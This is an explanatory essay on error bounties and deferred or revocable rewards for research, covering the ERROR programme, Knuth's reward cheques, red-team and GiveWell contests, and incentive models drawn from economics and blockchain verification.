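# Error bounties and deferred or revocable rewards for research

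## Hidden errors and two ways to make them costly

An error bounty is a payment to an outside checker who finds a mistake in a piece of research. With a deferred or revocable reward, the funder or employer holds back the researcher's pay for a time in case someone finds a mistake, or reclaims it if someone finds one later. Both schemes try to fix the same weakness. Journals, universities and funders reward research when they accept it, and authors rarely face any penalty for errors that go unnoticed until then.

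### Why a hidden error is usually free

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on national debt that became influential in Europe and strengthened the case for austerity. A key calculation in their spreadsheet covered only 15 of the 20 countries they had meant to include. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a doctoral student named Thomas Herndon found the mistake three years later when he tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment. It might have gone unnoticed if he had picked a different paper. Reinhart and Rogoff supplied their data and admitted the error, along with two others, though they maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

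Few people look for errors in published papers. In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) surveyed 330 leading journals and found that 123 offer no way to publish criticism of an earlier article. Many of the others set a deadline, and the median among those that gave a number was 12 weeks after publication. The team then sampled 2,066 articles published in 2018 by journals that accept criticism, and found published critiques of only 39 (1.9%). Authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques in the sample, and 41 of those replies asserted that the original conclusions were unchanged, which was surely right in some cases.

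People who want to check a paper often lack the materials, too. Most papers in the social and behavioural sciences still come without their data and code, according to *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, WesternU's summary of a 2026 study. Checking also does little for a career. Douglas Sheil and Erik Meijaard, two environmental researchers, complained in The Jakarta Post in January 2026 that careers depend on new papers and that pointing out other people's mistakes invites a backlash. They say their own correction to a 2023 paper on rubber plantations took almost two years to appear, and other authors had cited the paper 98 times by then. This is one side's account of a dispute, but such delays are common.

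### How common serious errors are, and how long they last

A serious error is one that changes a result or how a reader should understand it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many papers contain one, because errors must be found before they can be counted. The best recent evidence from human checkers comes from economics and political science. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur (2026) and 375 co-authors reran the analyses of 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. They found coding errors in about 25% of the articles, excluding trivial faults such as broken file paths. Some were large, such as massive duplication of observations or a treatment variable with the wrong labels for many or all observations. Other errors did not change the conclusions, so 25% overstates the rate of serious error, though it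 probably understates the rate of coding error because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. The checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% in the journal TMLR. The researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes of all kinds by hand and confirmed 263. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker had marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, with 62 on both lists. The checker's totals may be too low, because it caught only 60% of the 90 errors the team planted in their own papers.

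That hand check matters because a machine's error count is only about as reliable as the human verification behind it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three other language models, given full articles, each flagged "clear errors" in most of them. The share of articles flagged depended far more on the model than on the journal.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated the tests behind 274 published claims with new data and got a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151 of them (55.1%). The other claims were not necessarily the result of mistakes, since a claim can also fail to replicate because of bad luck in the original sample. Error bounties pay only for faults that a checker can point to.

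Formal correction seems rare compared with these rates. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, estimate that journals have retracted about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021. The comparison is rough, since retraction is a remedy for fraud as well as for honest error, and many errors call only for a correction notice. But if just one in ten of the articles with coding errors deserved retraction, that would be 2.5% of all articles, and a retraction rate of 0.12% would cover only about one in twenty of those.

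The same team found that the median delay from publication to retraction in the past decade was about two years. The mean is longer because some retractions take decades. NZ Doctor's *Killing the 'zombie papers'* gives an average of 1,045 days across 25,480 retracted articles. Both figures understate how long errors and frauds last, because they include only those that somebody found.

### The parts of each scheme

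The *producer* makes the research output and earns the reward for it. The producer can be a researcher, a laboratory, or an AI system together with its developer. A *checker* is a person or AI system that looks for errors in someone else's output. An *adjudicator* decides whether a reported error is real and how serious it is.

An *error bounty* is a payment to a checker for finding an error that the adjudicator confirms, usually larger for a more serious error. *Deferral* means holding back part or all of the producer's reward until a set period has passed without anyone finding a serious error. A *clawback* takes back a reward that the producer has already received. The *holding period* is the time during which the payer can still withhold or reclaim the reward.

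| | Error bounty | Deferral | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A sponsor such as a funder, journal or university; sometimes the producer | The funder or employer, once the holding period ends | The producer, who returns the money |
| Who receives | The checker | The producer, if no serious error has surfaced | The funder or employer |
| Who decides | The adjudicator, on the checker's report | The adjudicator, before the money is released | The adjudicator, after the producer has the money |
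| What the producer stands to lose | Reputation, plus the bounty if the producer funds it | Pay not yet received | Pay already received |

A bounty gives someone a reason to look for errors, but if a sponsor funds it, as in the ERROR programme for published psychology papers, the producer's own pay may not be at risk. Deferral and clawback put that pay at risk but don't reward anyone for finding errors.

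The *discovery probability* is the chance that someone finds an existing error within the holding period. The *discovery lag* is the time between the release of an output and the discovery of its error. Producers can respond to a penalty with *care*, which is effort that makes errors less likely, or with *concealment*, which is effort or a convenient omission that makes errors harder to find without making them rarer.

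### Knuth's cheques

The early model of an error bounty is the reward that Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, personally offers for errors in his books. In *Books in Print by Donald E. Knuth*, he promises at least $2.56 to the first person who reports a genuine error that is not already on his public lists. The sum is a programmer's joke. Knuth explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that 256 pennies make one hexadecimal dollar (256 is written as "100" in base 16).

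For years Knuth paid by personal cheque, but hardly anyone took the money. He reported in *Recent News* that recipients had cashed only 9 of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the beginning of 2006. He now issues certificates of deposit at the fictional Bank of San Serriffe, and readers seem to value them as trophies, just as they valued the cheques.

Two of Knuth's rules would suit any bounty: only the first report of an error earns the reward, and a public list shows which errors are already known. The rest of his scheme is harder to copy. Knuth writes the work, pays the rewards and judges the reports himself, which works because his readers trust him to admit a mistake. They also read him closely and value his acknowledgement. An ordinary paper has few such readers, and a $2.56 cheque from an author they don't know would be worth only the money.

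### When care pays

The economics of penalties for hidden conduct goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other, which a person makes when its expected utility beats that of the alternatives. Say an offence brings in an income Y, and with probability p the courts convict the offender and impose a punishment equivalent to losing f. The offender's expected utility is then

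p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value the offender places on money. Raising either p or f lowers the total, so either one deters.

Careless research differs from burglary in that carelessness only makes an error more likely, and care does not rule one out. Let e₀ be the chance of a serious error without care and e₁ the smaller chance with it. Write d for the discovery probability, L for the producer's loss on discovery, c for the cost of care and R for the reward. A producer who weighs only average payoffs expects

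- R − e₀ × d × L without care, and
- R − c − e₁ × d × L with care.

The second is at least as large as the first when

**(e₀ − e₁) × d × L ≥ c.**

Care is worthwhile for the producer when the fall in error probability, multiplied by the discovery probability d and the loss on discovery L, is at least the cost of care. If either d or L is zero, care is never worthwhile. The reward R does not appear in this condition, so a bigger reward encourages care only if the producer can lose it.

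Suppose an output earns its producer 10,000, and care costs 1,000 and cuts the chance of a serious error from 20% to 5%. If the producer loses the whole 10,000 when a serious error is discovered, care is financially worthwhile only if 0.15 × d × 10,000 ≥ 1,000, where d is the probability that such an error is discovered. That requires d to be at least two thirds.

| Discovery probability | Expected payoff without care | Expected payoff with care |
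|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1/3 | 9,333 | 8,833 |
| 2/3 | 8,667 | 8,667 |
| 0.8 | 8,400 | 8,600 |

The care may not be worth its cost. Spending 1,000 to cut the risk of a serious error by 15 percentage points comes to about 6,667 for each serious error avoided, and if the typical error does less harm than that, the money is better spent elsewhere. Becker made the same point about crime. He aimed to minimise the combined loss from offences and enforcement, which generally leaves some offences undeterred.

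One outside check costs 600 and finds an existing serious error 80% of the time. If every output gets one check, d is 0.8 and careful work pays 200 more than careless work. If the sponsor checks only a random sample of outputs, it must check at least five in six to bring d up to the required two thirds (0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3).

An 80% find rate is optimistic for a single AI reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the example, if the find rate were 71% on every output, careful work would still have a higher payoff than careless work, by 65. At the 60% that Bianchi and colleagues measured for their checker, its payoff would be lower by 100. These margins are only rough guides, because planted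 errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, and knowing this could help a producer who wants to conceal errors.

In Becker's model, catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs very little, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can let the probability of discovery, p, fall close to zero and raise the fine, f, to compensate. Research rewards leave much less room for this. If checkers found only one serious error in ten, the loss on discovery in the example would have to be about 66,667 to make care worthwhile, but a clawback can take back only the 10,000 reward. Damage to reputation may add to the loss, though the replies that Hardwicke and colleagues counted suggest that authors can often contest a criticism and carry on. If only the reward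 is at stake, checkers have to find two of every three serious errors, and ordinary publishing almost certainly finds far fewer unless somebody pays for the search.

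## How a bounty programme for published papers works

ERROR, short for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research, pays people to look for errors in published papers. The psychologist Malte Elson launched it at the University of Bern in February 2024 and runs it with Ian Hussey, who studies research practice, and Ruben Arslan, another psychologist. They took the idea from software companies such as Microsoft and Google, which pay outside hackers to report security flaws. The plan was to review about 100 papers in four years.

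### From choosing a paper to posting the report

ERROR focuses on influential papers, because their mistakes do the most damage. According to Nature, it selects papers in psychology and related fields that were published in respected journals since January 2015 and are still cited regularly. Authors can't nominate their own work.

The team then asks the authors for permission. Elson gave two reasons for this in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog in July 2025 as *The ERROR project*. Data and code often aren't public, so the programme needs the authors to supply them, and researchers are more likely to tolerate a programme that asks first. Authors who agree also commit to taking appropriate action if the review recommends it, according to *ERROR*, the University of Bern's official project page.

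Next, ERROR recruits a checker who has the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. Authors have no say in the choice, which also makes it harder for them to collude with the checker. The checker searches the paper, data and code for programming mistakes, mismatches between the code and the text, analyses that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations. This differs from peer review. Russell Poldrack, the Stanford psychologist who did the first check, explained in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he was looking closely at whether what the author had done was correct, not critiquing the study's design or interpretation.

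The author answers the checker's questions and can write a reply, which appears in the full report. As adjudicator, ERROR rates the severity of the findings and recommends what the author should do, such as asking the journal for a correction. The journal doesn't have to follow the recommendation, and its editor may decide that no correction is necessary. Authors can refuse a review, but once they have agreed to one they can't veto its findings. ERROR posts its reports on PsyArXiv, a public server for psychology papers.

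### Who earns what

Both sides receive money, and both have a fixed part and a part that depends on the result.

| Recipient | Swiss francs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 250 to 1,000 | For the review, even if it finds nothing |
| Checker | Up to 2,500 more | For errors, with more for worse ones |
| Author | 250 | For answering questions and providing the data |
| Author | 250 more | If the checker finds only minor errors or none |

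The programme pays a checker at least US$285 and reserves the top bonus for a review that leads to a recommendation to retract, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*.

A University of Bern fund provides 250,000 francs over four years, or 2,500 francs per paper if the programme reaches 100 papers. A sound paper costs 1,500 francs when the checker earns the full fee, and a paper that ERROR thinks the journal should retract costs 3,750 francs, including the top bonus. At those rates, the money would run out if more than 44 of the 100 papers drew the top bonus, even with nothing set aside for the organisers' time.

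Very little of the author's money depends on the paper being right. The producer in the previous section's worked example could lose a reward of 10,000, whereas here the author forgoes 250 francs, on a paper that may be nearly ten years old. So the payments can't do much to encourage care. They compensate authors for the trouble of finding old files and reassure them that a few minor errors won't count against them.

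### The first four reviews

ERROR posted its first review in May 2024. It covered a 2018 article by Jan Wessel, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, about the "go/no-go" task, in which people respond to a "go" signal and hold back at a "no-go" signal. The task measures self-restraint only if no-go signals are rarer than go signals and the trials follow each other closely. Wessel had surveyed studies that used the task and concluded that about 40% of them had unsuitable settings.

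Poldrack concentrated on this survey and rechecked 10% of the papers in it. He found a coding mistake in one figure, papers the literature search had missed, and values Wessel had copied incorrectly. None of this affected the results, and the journal's editor decided against a correction. When Wessel heard about the mistakes, he had his trainees recheck every paper in the survey, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones.

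Wessel then ran a simulation to estimate what everyone had missed. Nature reports the result as a 96% chance that at least one error remains in the data set. The Transmitter quotes a different calculation of his, a 52% chance that he and a trainee both made the same error and never caught it. Any large set of hand-copied numbers will produce something like the higher figure. If a table holds 320 values and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong value is 1 − 0.99³²⁰, or about 96%. This is a good reason for a bounty to pay by severity, since a flat rate per error would reward checkers for searching long tables whether or not the errors there changed anything.

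Another review covered a 2019 paper by Fernbach and colleagues on genetically modified foods. A reader of Gelman's blog quoted parts of the report, in which the reviewer attributed a few problems to probable typos and recommended having an independent researcher reproduce the results before submission.

In January 2025, ERROR announced a major error in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues, which Will Lowe had checked. The paper linked the disproportionate use of lethal force by police to racial bias in the surrounding region. The error affected a core conclusion, and ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. One researcher, in a post that ERROR shared, thought the error sounded like the common mistake of trying to control for population by dividing the outcome by it. This often fails because the ratio can still be correlated with population.

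Hehman publicized the finding himself, and other researchers called his response a model for the field. This reception should make it easier to recruit authors. It also means that an honest author loses very little when an error is found, which is what ERROR wants. Elson hopes for a culture in which researchers accept and report errors, and Poldrack asks anyone in his laboratory who makes a mistake to present it to the group, without blame. Clawbacks work the other way, because they penalize authors when errors are found. A funder that used both bounties and clawbacks would have to treat an author who volunteers an error much more gently than one who waits for a checker to find it.

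By July 2025 ERROR had published four reviews, including the one with the major error, which was far behind the plan. In August 2024 Hussey expected three more reviews the following month and estimated that the team would need to publish one about every two weeks. After July 2025 the team needed to publish another 96 in the 30 months before the funding ends in January 2028, or more than three a month.

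The delay matters because ERROR is also a research project. *ERЯOR*, a talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, lists two major goals: to estimate how common different kinds of error are, and to work out whether paying for error detection is worth the cost. Four reviews are far too few for either estimate, and the second has to include the money funders spend on new projects that build on flawed papers.

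### What author consent does to the sample

By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers and obtained the authors' agreement to review 17 of them (13%). Few authors answered the emails. Some who replied said that the data no longer existed or that they couldn't find them, and others cited legal limits on sharing. Elson doesn't press them, although some of the legal problems have technical solutions.

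Authors who agree to take part are unlikely to be typical. Wessel, for example, had gone to college with Elson, and the two discussed which of Wessel's papers would be suitable. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, so that a bad result couldn't hurt a former student who was still looking for a permanent job. This was considerate, and sensible for a first trial, but it meant that an author helped choose the paper. A programme that relies on permission will tend to miss papers with vulnerable co-authors, lost data or disorganised files.

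So we can't yet tell from ERROR's results how common serious errors are. Even if the four papers were a random sample, finding a major error in one of them would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Papers that never enter the programme add uncertainty that further reviews won't remove. If ERROR checked all 17 consenting papers and found major errors in four, the share among all 134 could still be as low as 3%, if the other 117 were sound, or as high as 90%, if they all had major errors. Both extremes are implausible. I suspect consenting papers are better than average, since authors with tidy files and a clear conscience have the least to fear, but a refusal is weak evidence about any single paper.

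Requiring authors' consent also weakens the threat of discovery where it would be most useful. An author who knows their paper contains a serious error can ignore the email asking for consent, and the error is then no more likely to be found than before ERROR existed.

There are ways around this. Abel Brodeur's team of economists and political scientists could rerun the analyses in 110 articles because the journals already required authors to share data and code. An AI checker that needs only the text of a paper can go through thousands without asking anyone, though it will miss errors visible only in the data. Elson has spoken to the German research foundation DFG and the Volkswagen Foundation about paying for error reviews of the research they support. A funder could also make agreement to a review a condition of the grant. Researchers would then have to decide whether to accept a review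 before they knew how the study would turn out, and would have a reason to keep their files in order.

### Three other ways to pay for criticism

Arslan had already offered a bounty on his own work, setting aside €2,500 from a fellowship and publishing a price list (Arslan, *Bug Bounty Program*). In 2020 he also adjudicated a trial in which five paid critics (a "red team") examined a psychology manuscript before its authors submitted it (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020, *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*). The largest sums came from GiveWell (2022), a charity evaluator that invited the public to criticise the analyses it uses to decide which programmes to fund.

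| | Arslan's bounty | Red Team Challenge | GiveWell's contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work open to criticism | His own papers, preprints and blog posts | One finished but unsubmitted manuscript | Its own cost-effectiveness analyses |
| Pay if the checker finds nothing | None | $200 | None |
| Pay for findings | €10 to €400 per error | $10 to $100 per issue, paid to charity | $500 for a qualifying entry, $5,000 to $20,000 for the best |
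| Adjudicator | Arslan | Arslan, as a neutral outsider | GiveWell |

Arslan pays €10 for a coding error that changes a number in the supplement, €50 for one that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion, and €400 for one that overturns the main conclusion in the abstract. Typos and missing citations earn a beer. He admits that a missing citation can be a serious fault, but he keeps the reward low so that people aren't tempted to argue about it endlessly. He pays once for each type of error, however often it recurs, and only to the first person who reports it. He pays more for errors in preprints than in published papers because he can still fix preprints easily.

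Before he offered money, Arslan put up an anonymous form for reporting mistakes. It brought in one submission, which was useful and led to a published correction. He got more corrections from people his research had offended, but he didn't want to offend people deliberately to get more. People with a grudge will check papers for free, but they choose which ones, so they are unlikely to check the work of an author who has offended nobody.

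The Red Team Challenge produced much more. Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript and gave the five critics full access to their materials, data and code. The critics sent in 107 reports in three weeks. Arslan judged that the reports contained 18 separate critical issues, five of them major. Two of the major issues were unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The others were weaknesses in the calculation of how many participants the study needed, a wrongly reported statistical test, and missing information about the sample. Coles and his colleagues delayed submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the problems.

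The fees came to $1,000 and the donations to $660, so each major issue cost about $330. That is cheap, but one manuscript is too few to estimate the cost for a typical paper, and the figure excludes the time that Arslan and the authors spent on 107 reports. The timing also helped, because Coles could still run another study, while someone who published a paper in 2018 can usually only correct the record. Lakens and Tiokhin point out that the critics would have been even more useful if they had joined before the authors collected any data.

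GiveWell received 49 entries to its 2022 contest and paid for all of them: two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500. One of its researchers read every entry and logged 100 distinct suggestions, so GiveWell paid about $1,000 in prizes per suggestion. It was paying for arguments that could materially change its estimates, so many of the suggestions weren't errors in ERROR's sense. Some entries proposed things that GiveWell was already doing but hadn't explained clearly. It expected one of the two first-prize entries to change its estimate for a water-chlorination programme by very roughly 5 to 10%. The other, on how to handle uncertainty, might change its methods more broadly. GiveWell didn't expect to add or drop any recommended charity.

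A bigger change came from a critique that predated the contest. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute had argued that GiveWell should model the long-term benefits of deworming as fading over time instead of staying constant. GiveWell expected this to lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30%, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000 afterwards. Although a prize can attract many critics, the most valuable criticism that GiveWell quantified came from people who already had their own reasons to examine its work.

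GiveWell also had a better reason to listen than most authors have. It uses its own analyses to direct money, so an undetected error makes its grants less effective. Authors have usually had most of the benefit from a paper once it is published.

### Why checkers are hard to find

Besides needing consent, which is one bottleneck, the ERROR team has trouble finding people who can check a paper and have no conflict of interest with its authors.

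Low pay is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't seem to put everyone off. Wessel suggested that a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year might well check a paper for $1,000. That is about four and a half days' pay at that salary, and ERROR's minimum fee is little more than one day's, which isn't much for checking somebody else's data and code. Yet 22 people volunteered for the five places on the red team, which paid $200 each. The comparison isn't exact, because they had a well-prepared manuscript, a three-week limit and the attraction of trying something new.

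A lack of time probably also plays a part. Journals now have too many manuscripts and too few reviewers, according to *Researchers discuss potential solutions for the feedback loop affecting scientific publishing* (2026), an interview with the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his co-author Kevin Gross. ERROR needs people from the same overworked group, but unlike most journals, it pays them.

The need for skill further limits who can check papers. Hussey thinks a checker may need more technical knowledge than the author, because the checker has to know which kinds of error are likely. The red team split this work among specialists in emotion research, study design, statistics and computational reproducibility, plus one wildcard. ERROR's first review relied on one person, who concentrated on one part of the paper. Training could eventually help. Hussey began teaching a master's course on error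 detection at Bern in 2023, and King's College London ran a similar one at a summer school in 2024.

People with these skills are often doctoral students or postdocs, who may later need a job, a grant or a good review from the people whose work they are criticising. Money doesn't easily make up for this risk. If a harsh report raises a young researcher's chance of losing a post worth 250,000 francs by one percentage point, the expected loss is 2,500 francs, which equals ERROR's top bonus. More severe errors earn larger bonuses, but presumably they also make the author more resentful. Anonymity would reduce the risk, and Arslan accepts anonymous reports on his own work, but an anonymous checker gets no public credit.

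Judging by the red team, lack of credit seems a weaker explanation. Its members didn't think they deserved authorship, and several saw little value in an academic paper given their career plans. They also told Lakens and Tiokhin that the donations for each error weren't a strong motivator, though they were happy to look for problems in return for decent pay. Five volunteers are a small sample, and credit may matter more to people who want to stay in academia. Checkers should get that credit through their own reports. If they were co-authors of the paper, they would have a reason to go easy on it, since severe criticism might make it unpublishable.

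I think skill and career risk explain more of the shortage than pay does, because the people best able to do the work often have the most to lose from it. Nobody has tested this, for example by offering different fees to similar groups of potential checkers. Recruitment can't account for all of the delay either. In June 2024, The Transmitter counted 12 reviews under way, besides the one already finished. Only three more had appeared by July 2025, so at least nine of those 12 were still unpublished.

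## Why checkers stop looking when errors are rare

Even a checker with the right skills and nothing to fear from the author needs a reason to spend days on someone else's data. If the only pay is a bounty for confirmed errors, that reason weakens as research improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

### The break-even bounty

Let e be the share of outputs with a serious error, q the chance that a check finds an error that is there, B the bounty and k the cost of a check. A checker who earns money only for finds, and who weighs only average earnings, will look when

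**e × q × B ≥ k.**

In the running example, a check costs 600 and finds 80% of serious errors. If all producers are careless, 20% of outputs contain a serious error, and the bounty must be at least 600 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 3,750 to cover the cost of checking. If they all take care, the error rate is 5% and the bounty must be at least 15,000. A bounty of 5,000 therefore attracts checkers while producers are careless, but checkers will leave once producers improve, because a check of careful work costs 600 and brings in 200 on average. Cheaper checks, perhaps by AI, would lower both thresholds, but the threshold for careful work would still be four times the threshold for careless work.

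People who hunt for software flaws do seem to choose their targets this way. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 159 bug hunters to rate 54 factors and interviewed 24 people for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was near the bottom. When choosing between programmes, hunters looked for signs that they were likely to find something, above all the range of systems they were allowed to test. Most respondents probably came from a list of people with recent public bug reports, so the survey provides little evidence about people who looked, found nothing and gave up.

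### When producers and checkers respond to each other

Producers respond to checkers as well. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which the producer decides whether to take care and the checker decides whether to look, each without first seeing the other's choice. Suppose a producer whose error is found loses the whole reward of 10,000, and the checker who finds it earns a bounty of 5,000. If every producer is careful, checkers don't look, so the 1,000 spent on care is wasted. But if every producer then becomes careless, checkers look at everything, and taking care is worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, producers take care some of the time and checkers look some of the time, at rates where neither side can gain by switching.

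Checkers are indifferent between checking and not checking when the error rate e satisfies e × 0.8 × 5,000 = 600, which gives e = 15%. The average error rate is 15% when two thirds of producers are careless. Producers are indifferent between being careful and being careless when checkers look at five in six outputs (83%), as in the first section.

| | Outputs checked | Careless producers | Error rate | Outputs with an error nobody finds |
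|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty 5,000, clawback 10,000 | 83% | 67% | 15% | 5% |
| Bounty 10,000, clawback 10,000 | 83% | 17% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Bounty 5,000, clawback 20,000 | 42% | 67% | 15% | 10% |

Doubling the bounty halves the error rate and leaves the amount of checking unchanged. The sponsor still pays an average of 500 per output, because checkers find half as many errors and earn twice as much for each.

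Doubling the clawback (say, by doubling the reward and making all of it reclaimable) at first makes producers more careful, because they have more to lose. Checkers then find fewer errors and gradually leave, until producers are tempted to be careless again. The error rate returns to where it began, but there is half as much checking and twice as many errors go undetected.

The political scientist George Tsebelis popularized this result with the example of crime and policing. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, set out the standard version. A criminal gains g from a crime and receives a punishment p if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector k and earns a reward r if it catches a crime. In equilibrium the crime rate is k/r and the inspection rate is g/p, so a larger punishment lowers the inspection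 rate but doesn't change the crime rate.

The result assumes that checkers are free to leave when the work stops paying and care only about the bounty, and that both sides have a good idea of how the other behaves. The payoffs also have to lie in the right range. With a bounty below 3,750, nobody checks and all producers are careless, whatever the clawback. Above 15,000, checkers check every output, so producers take care and the error rate is 5%. If the clawback is below 8,333, care doesn't pay even when every output is checked. Raising it from 8,000 to 10,000 would therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 15%, but further increases would not lower it.

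Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties matter again when the groups are finite. In their simulation, citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better, and chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each group. Crime usually dies out when penalties are high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and medium penalties work least well. But a strategy that dies out in the simulation can never return, so crime stays at zero even if no inspectors remain. This makes the result a weak argument for large clawbacks, because research constantly takes in new people, some of them careless. When inspectors are very scarce, as checkers of research are, the size of the penalty stops mattering, and crime takes over if it is rare at the start.

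### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists ran into the same problem with blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Repeating every computation on every machine takes a lot of computing power. In a design called an optimistic rollup, one participant posts the result of a batch of computations along with a deposit, and others have a set period, usually seven days, to challenge the result. A successful challenger receives part of the deposit. This arrangement resembles a deferred reward combined with an error bounty.

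This weakness is known as the verifier's dilemma. If the penalty stops people from cheating, checkers earn nothing and stop looking, which makes cheating safe. *It Takes Two* (2024) states that as the share of cheats tends to zero, no bounded reward for catching one can cover the cost of checking. *opML* (2024), which describes a scheme for checking the outputs of machine-learning models, concludes that a participant who cheats rarely enough will never get caught, because a rational checker never checks.

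Checkers can also check only part of the work. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) examines how to check the training of machine-learning models, which consists of many stages. In its experiments, checkers could gain by verifying fewer stages than the rules required, even when a substantial share of the participants were dishonest. Similarly, someone checking a paper could reproduce the main table but skip the code that cleaned the data.

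Deliberate cheating on a blockchain can fall to zero, but the error rate in the running example never falls below 5%, so a large enough bounty can keep research checkers working indefinitely. That bounty has to be 15,000, three times the 5,000 that seemed generous when most producers were careless.

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) analyses a game in which a producer caught making a false claim loses a deposit to the checker. A larger deposit makes false claims rarer but also reduces checking. A funder who paid bounties out of clawed-back grants would have the same problem. If the amount clawed back rose from 10,000 to 12,500 in the running example, the error rate would fall from 7.5% to 6%, and the share of outputs checked would fall from 83% to 67%.

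### Paying for the check

Paying checkers whether or not they find anything, as ERROR does with its base fee, makes them easier to recruit but doesn't by itself make them look for errors. A checker who accepts 600 keeps it even if they only skim the paper. Reading carefully adds the chance of a bounty, minus the cost of the work, so the expected gain from doing so is still e × q × B − k, whatever the fee. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, reject a simple fee for this reason and add that a larger one would give no more assurance.

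A fee is very effective if the sponsor can tell that the checker did the work. Suppose the sponsor announces that it will pay for a check of a random five in six outputs, and keeps its word. That is just enough checking to make care worthwhile, and the error rate falls to 5%. The fees come to 500 per output. A bounty of 5,000 would cost the sponsor the same on average, but the error rate would be 15%. Fees do better for the same money because the checkers keep checking when errors become rare.

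Penalties also work as intended again. If the clawback doubles to 20,000, the sponsor can halve the audits and spend 250 per output, and producers will still take care. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, points out that this saving disappears if the gain from cheating is far larger than the possible penalty. Random checks must then cover nearly everything.

The hard part is keeping the promise to keep auditing. Once producers take care, only one audit in 25 finds a serious error, so the sponsor pays 15,000 in fees for each serious error found. A finance committee could easily conclude that the programme is wasteful and cut it, even though the audits keep the error rate low. A multi-year contract with an outside auditor would make the programme harder to cut.

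Mamageishvili and Felten propose a way to verify that checkers did the work. Each checker has a secret number, and a formula combines it with the correct answer to determine whether that checker must post a response. A checker who skipped the computation can't tell whether a response is required, and loses a deposit by guessing wrong. Those who respond correctly receive a payment large enough to cover the checks for which no response was required. If a check costs 600 and the payment is 3,000, requiring a response from each checker one time in five covers the cost on average, ignoring the small expense of posting and tying up a deposit. In their model, larger and rarer payments are more efficient, up to the most the sponsor can pay at once.

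*One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) applies this kind of payment to Arbitrum One, a widely used rollup. It accounts for the possibility that an operator does the computation once and claims payment under several identities. A research sponsor would also have to guard against this.

A journal could borrow the idea by asking randomly chosen checkers for a figure that only a full rerun of the analysis would produce. A correct answer would show that they had run the code, but not that they had thought about it. If the code divides by the wrong variable, rerunning it produces the same wrong answer as the paper.

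### Planted errors

The remaining option is to introduce errors deliberately, so that checkers always have something to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner built their system, TrueBit, on this idea. The person who solves a task prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one and commits to both in encoded form. A random draw then decides which one they submit. On average, the draw forces an error in one task in a thousand. Checkers must decide whether to object before they learn the result of the draw, and those who catch a forced error share a jackpot.

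The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. At the running example's cost and find rate, with one planted error per thousand outputs and no other income, it would have to be 600 ÷ (0.001 × 0.8) = 750,000. TrueBit raises the money through a tax on each task, which its designers estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. Such a large prize also attracts abuse. An attacker can object to one forced error under a hundred names, which shrinks everybody's payout to almost nothing, and then submit a false answer after the low payouts have driven other checkers away. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping forced errors and jackpots and having several people solve each task, so that nobody can get away with doing nothing.

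Planting errors more often allows smaller prizes. Suppose all producers take care and the sponsor keeps the bounty at 5,000. A check earns 200 on average from real errors, 400 less than it costs. If the sponsor plants a similar error in one output in ten and pays the same bounty for it, a check earns another 0.1 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 400 on average, and checkers break even. The sponsor pays an average of 600 per output, the same as with a bounty of 15,000 for real errors alone, but never pays more than 5,000 for a single error. It can also estimate the find rate from the share of planted errors that checkers catch.

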